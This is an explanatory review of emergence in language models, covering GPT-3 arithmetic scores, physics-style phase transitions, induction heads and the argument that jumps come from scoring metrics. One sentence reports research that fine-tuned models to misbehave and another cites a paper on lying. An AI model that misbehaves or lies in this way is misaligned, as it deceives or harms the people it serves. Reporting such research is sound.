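# Emergence in language models: one sudden phase transition or several phenomena, and whether the analysis of gradient training can explain it

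## What emergence means in language models and what is disputed

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Emergence is the appearance of an ability that smaller or less trained models lack, such as adding numbers, answering exam questions or following instructions. Some abilities improve steadily as developers build larger models and train them for longer. Others stay near zero over a wide range of model sizes or training times and then rise steeply, and researchers disagree about why. Some see the steep rise as a change of state, like water boiling, while others attribute it to how the answers are scored. They also disagree about whether the mathematics of training can explain it. The dispute matters in practice because, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer, a dangerous skill such as finding and exploiting critical software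 flaws would be harder to handle if it arrived without warning.

### How a language model learns

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In OpenAI's GPT-3, a token averages about 0.7 words (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The basic training task consists entirely of this prediction, and nobody writes rules of grammar or arithmetic into the model.

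The loss is the penalty for wrong predictions. For a single token it is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is one half, and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. Training lowers the average loss over a very large body of text.

It does so by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers (175 billion of them in the largest GPT-3) that determine its output and that start out random. For each batch of text the computer works out the gradient, which records how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little. It then shifts every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

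new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Gradient-based training is this step, repeated a great many times.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of stacked layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes what the parts of a layer do. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. Each head computes how much weight the current token should give to each earlier one, then brings over a mix of their information using those weights. The rest of the layer then transforms the information at each position separately.

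A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data, so two runs of the same design with different seeds produce different models. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training, which lets researchers later test what the model could do at that point.

A trained model can pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its parameters. Brown and colleagues call this in-context learning. The user supplies an instruction, some worked examples, or both, and the model continues the pattern. A "few-shot" test supplies several examples, typically between 10 and 100 in their experiments, while a "zero-shot" test supplies none.

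Scale means a model's number of parameters, the amount of its training data or the amount of computation used to train it. A scaling law is an empirical formula by which the loss falls smoothly as scale grows. It is usually a power law, in which each tenfold increase in scale reduces the loss by roughly the same proportion. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) cite such curves holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. But a scaling law describes the average loss over all kinds of text, which can fall smoothly even when the loss on particular kinds of text changes abruptly.

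### A definition with a loose and a strict reading

Wei and colleagues gave the definition that most later work starts from. An ability is emergent, they wrote, if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. It follows, in their account, that nobody could have predicted the ability by extending the trend of the smaller models. On a graph of score against scale, the score stays near the level of random guessing up to some threshold and then climbs well above it. (Random guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question, and next to nothing on open-ended arithmetic.)

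As CSET notes, the formal definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, though both were plainly intended. Taken literally, it covers the skills of a professional basketball player, who lacked them at age five and acquired them through years of small improvements. So "emergence" has a loose sense, in which an ability is absent at one scale and present at another, and a strict sense, in which the ability also appears abruptly and unpredictably. A "breakthrough" is an abrupt rise in a measured score between neighbouring scales or training steps, whatever its cause, and an ability can emerge in the loose sense without one.

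In an older usage from complexity science, emergence means a new organisation of a system that allows a simpler description of it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, would reserve the word for this meaning.

Wei and colleagues also warn against treating an ability's threshold as fixed. Better training data, for instance, may let a smaller model acquire the ability. Later results on their best-known example have confirmed this.

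### Three-digit addition in GPT-3

Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested each on 2,000 random addition problems for each number of digits. For three-digit addition, they drew both numbers from 0 to 999 and posed each problem as a plain question. The few-shot prompt contained 50 worked examples. Only exactly correct answers counted.

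| Parameters | Two-digit addition, % correct | Three-digit addition, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.15 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.45 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.30 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.75 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.90 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 |
| 175 billion | 100 | 80.4 |

The six smallest models score below 1% on three-digit sums, and the next two score 8% and 80%. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 test problems and found only 17, and the model's mistakes included failures to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

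Model size doubles from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters, then jumps by a factor of more than 13 to 175 billion, with no model in between, so we cannot tell from the scores how steep the rise was. It is also not obvious where to put the threshold. Wei and colleagues place it at 13 billion parameters, where the score first starts to rise, although most of the improvement comes above that size. The task is also scored with a threshold metric, which counts each answer as right or wrong, so a model that gets two digits out of three scores zero, just like a model that outputs nonsense. A continuous metric, such as the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, would distinguish the two. Brown and colleagues found relatively smooth improvement with size on most of their GPT-3 tasks, so this sharp rise was not the usual pattern.

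Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, tested three newer models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on three-digit addition, with one worked example in the prompt. The models answered between 98.5% and 100% of the problems correctly. These problems were easier than GPT-3's because none required carrying. Still, a GPT-3 model of about the same size had scored only 0.9%, and the newer models had no special training in arithmetic. GPT-3's improvement between 13 and 175 billion parameters in 2020 therefore did not reveal a minimum size for learning to add.

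### Model size, training step and amount of data

The GPT-3 table compares finished models of different sizes. An ability can also appear as the number of training steps or the amount of data increases, and researchers often switch between these three variables without saying so.

Part of the trouble is that training computation and parameter count tend to rise together. Wei and colleagues plot most of their curves against computation and report that plots against parameter count have similar shapes, because most model families have increased the two roughly in proportion. They do not plot against the amount of data, since many families, including GPT-3's, used the same number of training examples at every size. When a family does not increase computation and parameters in the usual proportion, the threshold moves. Gopher and Chinchilla, two models from DeepMind, took similar amounts of computation,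 and both score well above chance on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They cross the threshold at about the same amount of computation, but Gopher does so with 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla with 70 billion.

Researchers look for a jump during training by testing one model's checkpoints in order. Barez and colleagues describe a much-studied case that Olsson and colleagues found in 2022, the formation of induction heads. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. In the models Olsson's group studied, they formed in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The models' use of context improved sharply in the same window, though the overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

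In ordinary training, each step uses new text, so the number of steps and the amount of data increase together. Training repeatedly on a small, fixed set of examples separates the two. Some networks trained this way show grokking, in which they fit the training examples early, stay near chance on new examples for a long time, and then improve abruptly. Because the amount of data is fixed, this jump occurs with more training steps alone.

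An ability that appears suddenly during training need not appear suddenly as model size increases. Suppose the ability always arrives suddenly, but at a time that varies widely from run to run. Performance would jump within each run where the ability arrives, but the average over many finished models at each size could rise gradually, because the share that made the jump before training stopped would grow slowly with size. Conversely, an ability could build up gradually within every run and still rise steeply with model size, if larger models get much further along by the end of training. The shape of either curve is therefore weak evidence about the shape of the other.

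### What a physicist means by a phase transition

Wei and colleagues call the jump in score a phase transition, by which they mean a dramatic change in behaviour that people would not have foreseen by examining smaller systems. Physicists use the term more narrowly, for a change in a system's state at a critical value of the control variable, the quantity they vary. They identify the state by measuring another quantity, the order parameter.

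For water at ordinary pressure, temperature can be the control variable and density the order parameter. At 100 °C the density drops by a factor of about 1,600 without taking any intermediate value. This jump makes the transition first-order.

In iron, the order parameter is the magnetisation, which measures how closely the atoms' magnetic directions line up. It is zero above about 770 °C and grows from zero as the iron cools below that temperature. The curve has a kink at this critical point but no jump, so the transition is called second-order, or continuous.

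A crossover is a smooth change with no critical point. Water can also change this way. The boiling line on a chart of pressure against temperature ends at 374 °C and about 218 atmospheres. If water is pressurised beyond that point, heated, and then depressurised, it turns from liquid to gas without a jump in density. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review of the concept across the sciences, notes that abruptness and novelty are separate. Boiling is abrupt even though liquid and gas differ only in degree, while a glass acquires new properties without any discontinuity.

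Strictly speaking, the jump and the kink exist only in an infinite system. In a finite one, every average is a ratio of finite sums of terms of the form e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy of one arrangement of the molecules, T is the temperature and k is a constant. Each term varies smoothly with temperature, so the ratio does too. A toy model of a first-order transition shows how sharpness returns as the system grows. Let N molecules be either all liquid or all gas, and let the advantage of gas, per molecule, grow in proportion to the distance above the critical temperature T_c. Then

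P(gas) = 1 / (1 + e^(−aN(T − T_c)))

where a is a positive constant. This is an S-shaped curve, and its width shrinks as 1/N. With ten molecules the rise is gradual. With the 10^25 or so in a kettle, no thermometer could distinguish it from a jump.

A steep rise alone cannot show that a language model has gone through a phase transition, since a crossover can be steep too. Better evidence would be a rise that keeps getting sharper as the system gets larger, approaching a true jump or kink. For language models, it is not clear how to define the system's size in that test. Many graphs of emergence already use the number of parameters as the control variable, so some other quantity would have to serve as the system size N.

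McKenzie credits Wei and colleagues with making the phase-transition idea "concrete and rigorous". This seems generous, because Wei and colleagues have a control variable and a score but no infinite-size limit and no argument that accuracy is the right order parameter. McKenzie later says that researchers are still struggling to agree on metrics that show clear discontinuities. Barez and colleagues use "phase transition" broadly, for qualitative shifts in behaviour or in a model's internals, and explicitly do not assume that the change is discontinuous.

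### The two disputes

Researchers disagree about what emergence is. Some describe it as a sudden phase transition, in which a model enters a new state and gains abilities that the old state did not support. Others attribute the jumps in ability to how researchers measure it, because a threshold metric can make steady improvement look sudden. Still others hold that the term covers several different phenomena, so no single account will fit every case.

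The other dispute is about what kind of theory could explain emergence. Some researchers think that analysing gradient-based training is not enough, and that an explanation has to start at a higher level, for example from scaling laws and the structure of language. Others think the analysis can succeed, and cite simple networks in which the equations of gradient-based training produce long plateaus followed by rapid falls in the loss.

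Even if researchers agreed on what emergence is, they would still have to work out which theory explains it. If the jumps are real transitions, there are competing theories to choose from, and Barez and colleagues describe two with quite different starting points. One follows the path of training, which can linger near a flat region of the loss before the loss drops quickly. The other, singular learning theory, studies the geometry of the whole parameter space and the complexity of the solutions in it. If the jumps come from measurement, a model that improves smoothly at addition has still learned to add, and a theory is still needed to explain how. And if emergence is several phenomena, the analysis of gradient-based training might explain a sudden change within a single run but not why one finished model can add and a smaller one cannot.

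## The view that emergence is a sudden phase transition

Researchers who see emergence as a phase transition think that a model reorganises itself internally and that this produces new abilities. On this view, an ability depends on a mechanism with several parts, which does little until it is complete. Training can therefore go on for a long time without any sign of the ability, which appears when the last part forms. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, holds that these transitions happen during training and treats model size as secondary, because a model's loss predicts its abilities better than its parameter count does.

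The idea of sudden phase transitions in AI is older than language models. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, recount that in 1987 Huberman and Hogg found that the hardest problems for AI search programs lay near the boundary between solvable and unsolvable ones. Physicists later found sharp thresholds in very simple neural networks as they varied the ratio of training examples to adjustable parameters. For today's language models, the evidence is mostly experimental.

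### Abilities that appear with scale

In 2022, Wei and colleagues assembled the best-known evidence from finished models in several families. The table lists some of the abilities they counted as emergent, with the training computation at which each appeared. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. LaMDA and PaLM are language models from Google.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training computation |
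|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, writing out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Maths word problems, writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
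| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Grounded conceptual mappings | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

In the two rows that mention writing out the steps, the listed size is the one at which writing out intermediate steps began to help. In the conceptual mappings test, a model has to learn, for instance, compass directions laid out in a grid of text. TruthfulQA consists of questions that its makers chose because GPT-3 got them wrong. In Word in Context, a model has to judge whether a word means the same thing in two sentences.

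The Word in Context benchmark is the best example for the phase-transition view. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on it, even at their largest sizes. Brown and colleagues suspected GPT-3's architecture or its next-token training, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM then did better than chance without any such redesign, improving sharply between 62 and 540 billion parameters, about a tenfold increase in computation. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted failure, and even GPT-3's developers were wrong about the cause.

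Wei and colleagues call this kind of surprise a phase transition. Their underlying idea, that a change in quantity can become a change in kind, comes from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". They concede that scoring may cause some of the steepness, but point out that jumps also appear on multiple-choice tasks, where a model doesn't have to get every part of a long answer right.

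The thresholds in the table are out of date. Baeumel and colleagues found that models with 7 to 9 billion parameters add three-digit numbers almost perfectly. Leading models have scored close to 90% on MMLU since 2024. Microsoft reported that year that Phi-3-mini, a small model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, scored 69%. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 7.5 × 10^22 operations, a quarter of what GPT-3 needed to rise above chance on that test. Even in 2022, the thresholds differed between model families. On a test of basic arithmetic, accuracy rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations for GPT-3 and about 10^23 for LaMDA.

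A defender of the view can fairly reply that thresholds also move in physics. Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, but the transition is still sudden. However, physicists have measured the jump in density at many pressures, whereas Wei and colleagues had only a handful of models in each family. On TruthfulQA and the conceptual mappings, only the largest model in a family rose above chance, so we cannot tell from these results whether performance jumps or rises gradually with scale.

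### Induction heads

The evidence from training is stronger because researchers have identified the mechanism that appears. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines how models at the AI company Anthropic learn to use earlier text to predict later text.

An induction head depends on another attention head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head, which copies information about each token to the position after it. For example, a passage might contain "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, with each word being one token. The previous-token head records at the position of "Dursley" that the token before it was "Mrs". When the model reaches the second "Mrs", the induction head attends to the earlier position whose record matches, which is that of "Dursley", and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

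The induction head uses the previous-token head's output, so a standard model needs at least two layers to form the pair. A head working alone determines where to attend by comparing the current token with each earlier one, and it has no information about what preceded those earlier tokens. The rule works for any tokens, so Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by showing each model a random sequence of tokens twice and checking which heads attended to the right position and raised the probability of the right token.

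They examined 34 transformers, from one-layer models up to one with 13 billion parameters, using snapshots from one training run of each. To measure how much a model gained from context, they compared its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15. It rose to about 0.4 in the window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens and then stayed there. More than three quarters of the final gain from context came in this window. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

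As the induction heads formed, the models' pattern of successes and errors on 10,000 test tokens changed direction. One-layer models showed none of this. The errors were consistent with how induction heads work. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared before, and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted another "Mrs Dursley".

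Two changes at the same time could still have separate causes, so Olsson and colleagues intervened. One experiment changed the architecture so that a single layer could build an induction head. An attention head chooses where to look by comparing the current position with a vector, called a key, at every earlier position. The researchers let each head mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

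new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, during training. This change lets a head see what preceded each token without help from another head. If induction heads cause the improvement, one-layer models should now show it too. They did, and two-layer models showed it earlier in training than they had without the change.

The researchers also removed attention heads from trained models one at a time, more than 50,000 times in all. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all the gain from context came from the induction heads. Removing most other heads slightly increased that gain. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a safety research group, reported that his group had replaced a previous-token head with an exact rule to look at the token before. The rule avoided 99% of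 the increase in loss that removing the head would have caused. A simple rule for the induction head avoided about 65%, so the induction head was doing something more complicated than the textbook description.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports the same coincidence in small transformers trained on an artificial labelling task, where the loss dropped suddenly to almost zero as the induction heads formed. In the finished model, blocking the direct route from the first-layer heads to the output only lowered accuracy from 99.99% to 99.98%. Those heads had contributed directly earlier in training, so training had replaced one way of doing the task with another, which is close to what people mean by a phase transition.

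The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models, and they had only about 15 snapshots of each, with the number of training steps doubling from one snapshot to the next. A window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is one doubling, which is about the narrowest they could have detected. They also raise the possibility of a common cause. The model may be learning at that moment to combine heads across layers in general, with induction heads as only one of the results.

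The small models were saved far more often, about every 50 million tokens, and they changed at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens. But the learning rate was still increasing during the first 1.5 billion tokens, as it usually does at the start of training, so the early part of the change overlapped with this increase. The overlap might affect how abrupt the change looks, but it cannot explain why one-layer models behave differently, since they had the same learning rate schedule.

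### Measurements modelled on physics

Some researchers have looked for transitions using the kinds of quantities physicists use. Hong and Hong trained a very small transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, and repeated the training with five seeds. At each checkpoint they had the model generate 30,000 characters and counted a word as correct if it appeared anywhere in the training text.

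Around epochs 230 to 250 of 600, several measures changed together, though the loss curves stayed smooth. The average length of correct words began to rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. In one example, the model had been producing "y" and then "yo", and now mostly produced the full word "you".

Hong and Hong also cut the text into windows of 21 words and counted the correct and incorrect words in each. If words of one kind appeared rarely and independently, their counts would follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, so the dispersion (the ratio of variance to mean) would be 1. The dispersion for correct words started near 1 and ended well below it, while the dispersion for incorrect words moved from well below 1 to near it. They take this swap, along with a matching break in a measure of the distribution's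 whole shape, as evidence of an internal reorganisation, and argue that agreement among several continuous measures rules out an artefact of scoring.

The measures are probably not independent enough for this argument. Suppose that every generated word has the same independent chance p of being correct. The number of correct words in a 21-word window then has mean 21p and variance 21p(1 − p), so the dispersion (variance divided by mean) is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. As p rises from near 0 to near 1, the two values swap, even if the only change in the text is that more words are correct. Each word is also scored as either right or wrong, so steady progress on single characters could produce a steep rise in the number of correct words.

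This arithmetic does not explain why, during the transition, the dispersion for correct words briefly returned to 1 before falling again, while the variety of errors increased. Hong and Hong compare this temporary worsening to a system crossing a barrier between two states, as happens in a first-order transition. However, the changes are less closely timed than the word "synchronised" suggests, because the growth in correct vocabulary that they count as part of the event runs from epoch 250 to 400.

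Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, look inside much larger models. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector, and every layer modifies it. At a given layer, the tokens of one document form a cloud of points. Song and colleagues describe the cloud with two quantities:

u = |δ|² / √(tr C²)  and  d = (tr C)² / tr C²

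Here δ is the vector from the average token of all the other documents to the average token of this one, and C is the covariance matrix, which describes how the document's own tokens spread out. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A large u means that the document stands out clearly from the others. The effective number of directions in which its tokens vary is d, so if they vary equally in k directions, d equals k. As a document passes through the layers, it traces a path on a chart of u against d.

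The researchers ran 96 long documents through 8 trained models from 5 families, and through 156 untrained networks with the same architectures but random parameters inside their layers. The paths in the trained models all entered a small central region of the chart, typically about a tenth of the way through the layers, and stayed there. Only 8 of the untrained networks ended up mostly in the centre. In 58 of the others, the tokens of a document collapsed towards one another, and in the remaining 90 they scattered into something like noise.

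Song and colleagues tracked the change during training using 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, which are copies of the model saved throughout its training and released by its developers. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of deep-layer states in the central region rose from almost none to the great majority. In untrained networks, a document's movement at one layer tends to continue in the next, and the strength of this tendency fell from about 0.54 to about zero over the same interval. The rate at which neighbouring paths draw together turned positive without a jump.

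The public release has no checkpoint between steps 256 and 512, so the change could have been gradual over that doubling of training time. Before any training, 89% of the deep-layer states were already in the central region, and they left it before coming back. Song and colleagues explain that the untrained network is only passing through the region, and its strong tendency to keep moving supports this. Even so, position on the chart cannot by itself distinguish the untrained network from the trained one, whereas density alone distinguishes water from steam. Song and colleagues also drew the region's boundary by comparing trained models with untrained ones, so the measure partly reflects how closely Pythia has come to resemble a fully trained model.

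They suggest that their transition is consistent with the formation of induction heads. Each Pythia step processes about 2 million tokens, so the jump falls between roughly 0.5 and 1.1 billion tokens. That is at the early end of the range for Olsson's small models and well before the range for the large ones. The two events may be related, but nobody has shown that they are the same.

Similar changes occur in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes work by Turner and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models to misbehave and found that the responsible parameter changes occurred within a narrow range of steps. Arnold and Lörch (2025) built order parameters for such transitions and found that behaviour changed substantially later than the peak in gradient size. A model's output can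 therefore lag behind its most intense period of learning, and when a transition appears to happen depends on which quantity a researcher measures.

### Whether the change sharpens with size

All of these studies have a control variable and at least one candidate order parameter, but they lack evidence that the change becomes sharper as the system grows. Such evidence would distinguish a phase transition from a steep crossover.

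| Study | Control variable | Candidate order parameter | Evidence of sharpening with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Training computation or parameters | Task score | None |
| Olsson and colleagues | Tokens of training | Gain from context; strength of induction heads | None; the gain is about equal at all sizes above one layer |
| Hong and Hong | Training epoch | Word statistics | None; one model size |
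| Song and colleagues | Training step | Share of states in the central region | Expected with more layers, but not shown |

Physicists test for sharpening with a method called finite-size scaling. *Latent Object Permanence* (2026) gives the standard formula, applied to language models:

m ≈ N^(−β/ν) × F((γ − γ_c) × N^(1/ν))

Here m is the order parameter, γ is the control variable with critical value γ_c, and N is the size of the model. The constants β and ν are positive, and F is a single curve shared by models of every size. Because N multiplies the distance from the critical value, the width of the transition is proportional to N^(−1/ν). If ν were 1, a model 100 times larger would have a transition 100 times narrower. To run the test, researchers measure m in systems of several sizes, rescale the curves according to the formula, and check whether they coincide.

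For model size, *Latent Object Permanence* offers this only as a hypothesis. Its models range from 1.5 to about 30 billion parameters but come from five families, so they differ in much more than size. Hong and Hong leave finite-size scaling to future work, along with the question of whether their transition is first-order. Song and colleagues treat the number of layers as the relevant size. The trained and untrained regions on their chart overlap in a band, which they expect to narrow in deeper networks, but they have not measured whether it does.

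*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) looks for a transition at a critical model size by measuring the gradient in six Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gradient's size falls steadily up to 1 billion parameters, where it is 37% below the overall trend, and is slightly larger at 2.8 billion. This is weak evidence for a transition because the dip depends on one model, Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, while the Pythia models closest to it in size have 24. The paper attributes part of the dip to this difference in architecture.

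Studies of training are better suited to this test than comparisons of finished models, because they vary the training step and can use parameter count as the size of the system. The induction-head experiments come close to the right design, with six full-scale models from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. More closely spaced snapshots could have shown whether the window narrows in larger models. So far, the experiments establish that some changes in training are fast and that at least one of them has a known mechanism. "Phase transition" remains an analogy in all of them, and Olsson and colleagues present it as one when they compare their change to melting ice. The physical term is better justified in calculations for simplified networks, including one that derives a first-order transition for learning to copy.

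### Transitions in sampling temperature

The term also appears in research on sampling temperature, a setting that affects how a trained model writes. The software picks each next token at random, using the model's probabilities as the odds. A temperature of T replaces each probability p with one proportional to p^(1/T). If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 2 makes them 75% and 25%, while a temperature of 0.5 makes them about 99% and 1%. The text is predictable at low temperatures and gibberish at very high ones.

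Guo (2026), in *Generative Criticality in Large Language Model Temperature Scaling*, treats the tokens of a generated text like a line of tiny magnets. Near a particular temperature, the order parameter changes quickly and the susceptibility, which measures how strongly the tokens vary together, peaks sharply. In physics, both are signs of a phase transition. *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026) goes further by applying finite-size scaling, which compares the magnetisation and related quantities across systems of different sizes. However, it studies a mathematical model that produces random sentences and does not learn.

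Raising the sampling temperature until a chatbot writes nonsense does not change its parameters, and lowering the temperature restores sensible text. A critical temperature for generated text is therefore not evidence about whether a model acquires its abilities suddenly.

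## The view that the jumps come from how ability is measured

A model can improve steadily while its test score stays near zero and then rises sharply, if the test gives no credit for partly correct answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that this explains many of the jumps Wei and colleagues collected. They accept that large models can do things small ones cannot, but dispute that a model family's outputs change sharply and unpredictably as the models grow.

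### From a smooth loss to a steep score

The argument starts from scaling laws. Suppose the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N:

loss per token = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The loss on a token is −log p, so the probability of getting one token right is

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. Now suppose the answer is L tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

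accuracy ≈ p^L

Schaeffer and colleagues concede that real errors are not independent and use the formula as an approximation. For an answer of ten tokens it gives these values:

| Probability of getting each token right | Average number of correct tokens out of 10 | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds two correct tokens but barely changes accuracy, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds less than one and lifts accuracy from 35% to 90%. Schaeffer and colleagues use token edit distance as a fairer measure. It is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the model's answer. This is about L(1 − p), so it falls linearly as p rises.

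Multiple-choice tests have a threshold too, even though the answer is a single letter. A question counts as right only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability, so with two options, a shift in that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score on the question from zero to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which a model has a continuous hidden score and the benchmark measures only how often that score exceeds a cut-off.

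Schaeffer and colleagues add that too little data can exaggerate a jump in two ways. A model whose true accuracy is 0.1% will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. And if a model family has few large models, the graph joins a low point to a high one with nothing in between.

Under the formula, a model family has to cut its per-token loss on the answers about 22-fold to go from 10% accuracy to 90%, whatever the length of the answer. A longer answer delays the rise until the models are larger, but it does not make the rise steeper on the logarithmic size axis that most graphs of emergence use. The formula alone therefore cannot explain a steep rise, which also requires the loss on that particular task to fall much faster than the average loss over all text usually does.

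GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition suggest that improvement with size sped up abruptly, even after allowing for whole-answer scoring. Under the formula, the logarithm of the accuracy is proportional to the per-token loss, so the scores can be used to estimate how that loss changed. It fell by about 28% from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, a 54-fold increase. It then fell by 47% with the next doubling, to 13 billion, and by a further 91% between 13 billion and 175 billion. This calculation is rough, since the smallest model's score rests on three correct answers out of 2,000, but a single power law does not fit the results.

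### Three tests of the idea

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, with two worked examples in each prompt. On answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped as the models grew, but token edit distance on the same outputs improved smoothly. When the researchers generated more test problems, they found that even the small models' accuracy was above chance, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as p^L predicts.

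Four models are too few to establish that a curve is smooth. None lies between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, where much of the rise in accuracy takes place, so no metric could reveal a bend in that range. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) also object that the graph with the extra test problems has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look modest.

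Berti and colleagues doubt that token edit distance measures arithmetic skill at all. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and an answer of 2724 is only one token away from it but wrong by 7,000. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* argues for partial credit with a different example, in which 376 seems a much better answer to 100 plus 278 than −9.34. This example supports scoring answers by numerical closeness, which edit distance ignores. Counted digit by digit, 978 would score the same as 376, because each differs from the correct answer, 378, by one digit.

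Schaeffer and colleagues next examined BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which researchers had tested several model families. If the jumps came from the models, they should appear under every reasonable metric. Schaeffer's team calculated an emergence score for each combination of task, metric and model family by dividing the range of the results by the typical change in results between neighbouring model sizes. GPT-3's three-digit addition would score about 320. At most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a separate list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match, which requires the whole output to be right, together accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

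Berti and colleagues report that the cut-off for emergence was a score of 100, which they consider too strict. A family of four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of only 8.5. The 92% should be compared with the share of all tasks that use those two metrics, because if most tasks use them, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause.

More direct evidence comes from the LaMDA models, whose outputs on BIG-bench were public. When Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy had jumped, the jumps disappeared. The Brier score measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

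Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. One experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off rose abruptly. In two others, networks learned to classify handwritten characters or digits, and a steep rise appeared when the researchers gave credit only for getting a whole set of images right. These experiments show that a threshold is enough to create a jump, but they cannot show that thresholds created the jumps in language models.

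The paper's conclusion is more modest than its title. Schaeffer and colleagues write that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, but that their work does not rule out real emergence in language models. They allow that some jumps may be real breaks in a scaling law while others come from the metric. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describing a mirage that "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

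### Jumps that survive a continuous score

If the measurement account is right, a jump should flatten out under a continuous metric. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) states that a discontinuity in the continuous score itself would count against this account.

Some apparent counterexamples are weak because a metric can give partial credit and still not be smooth. Berti and colleagues cite a jump in French-to-English translation under BLEU, a score based on the runs of words that a translation shares with a reference translation. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BLEU usually counts runs of up to four words, so a perfect three-word translation can score zero.

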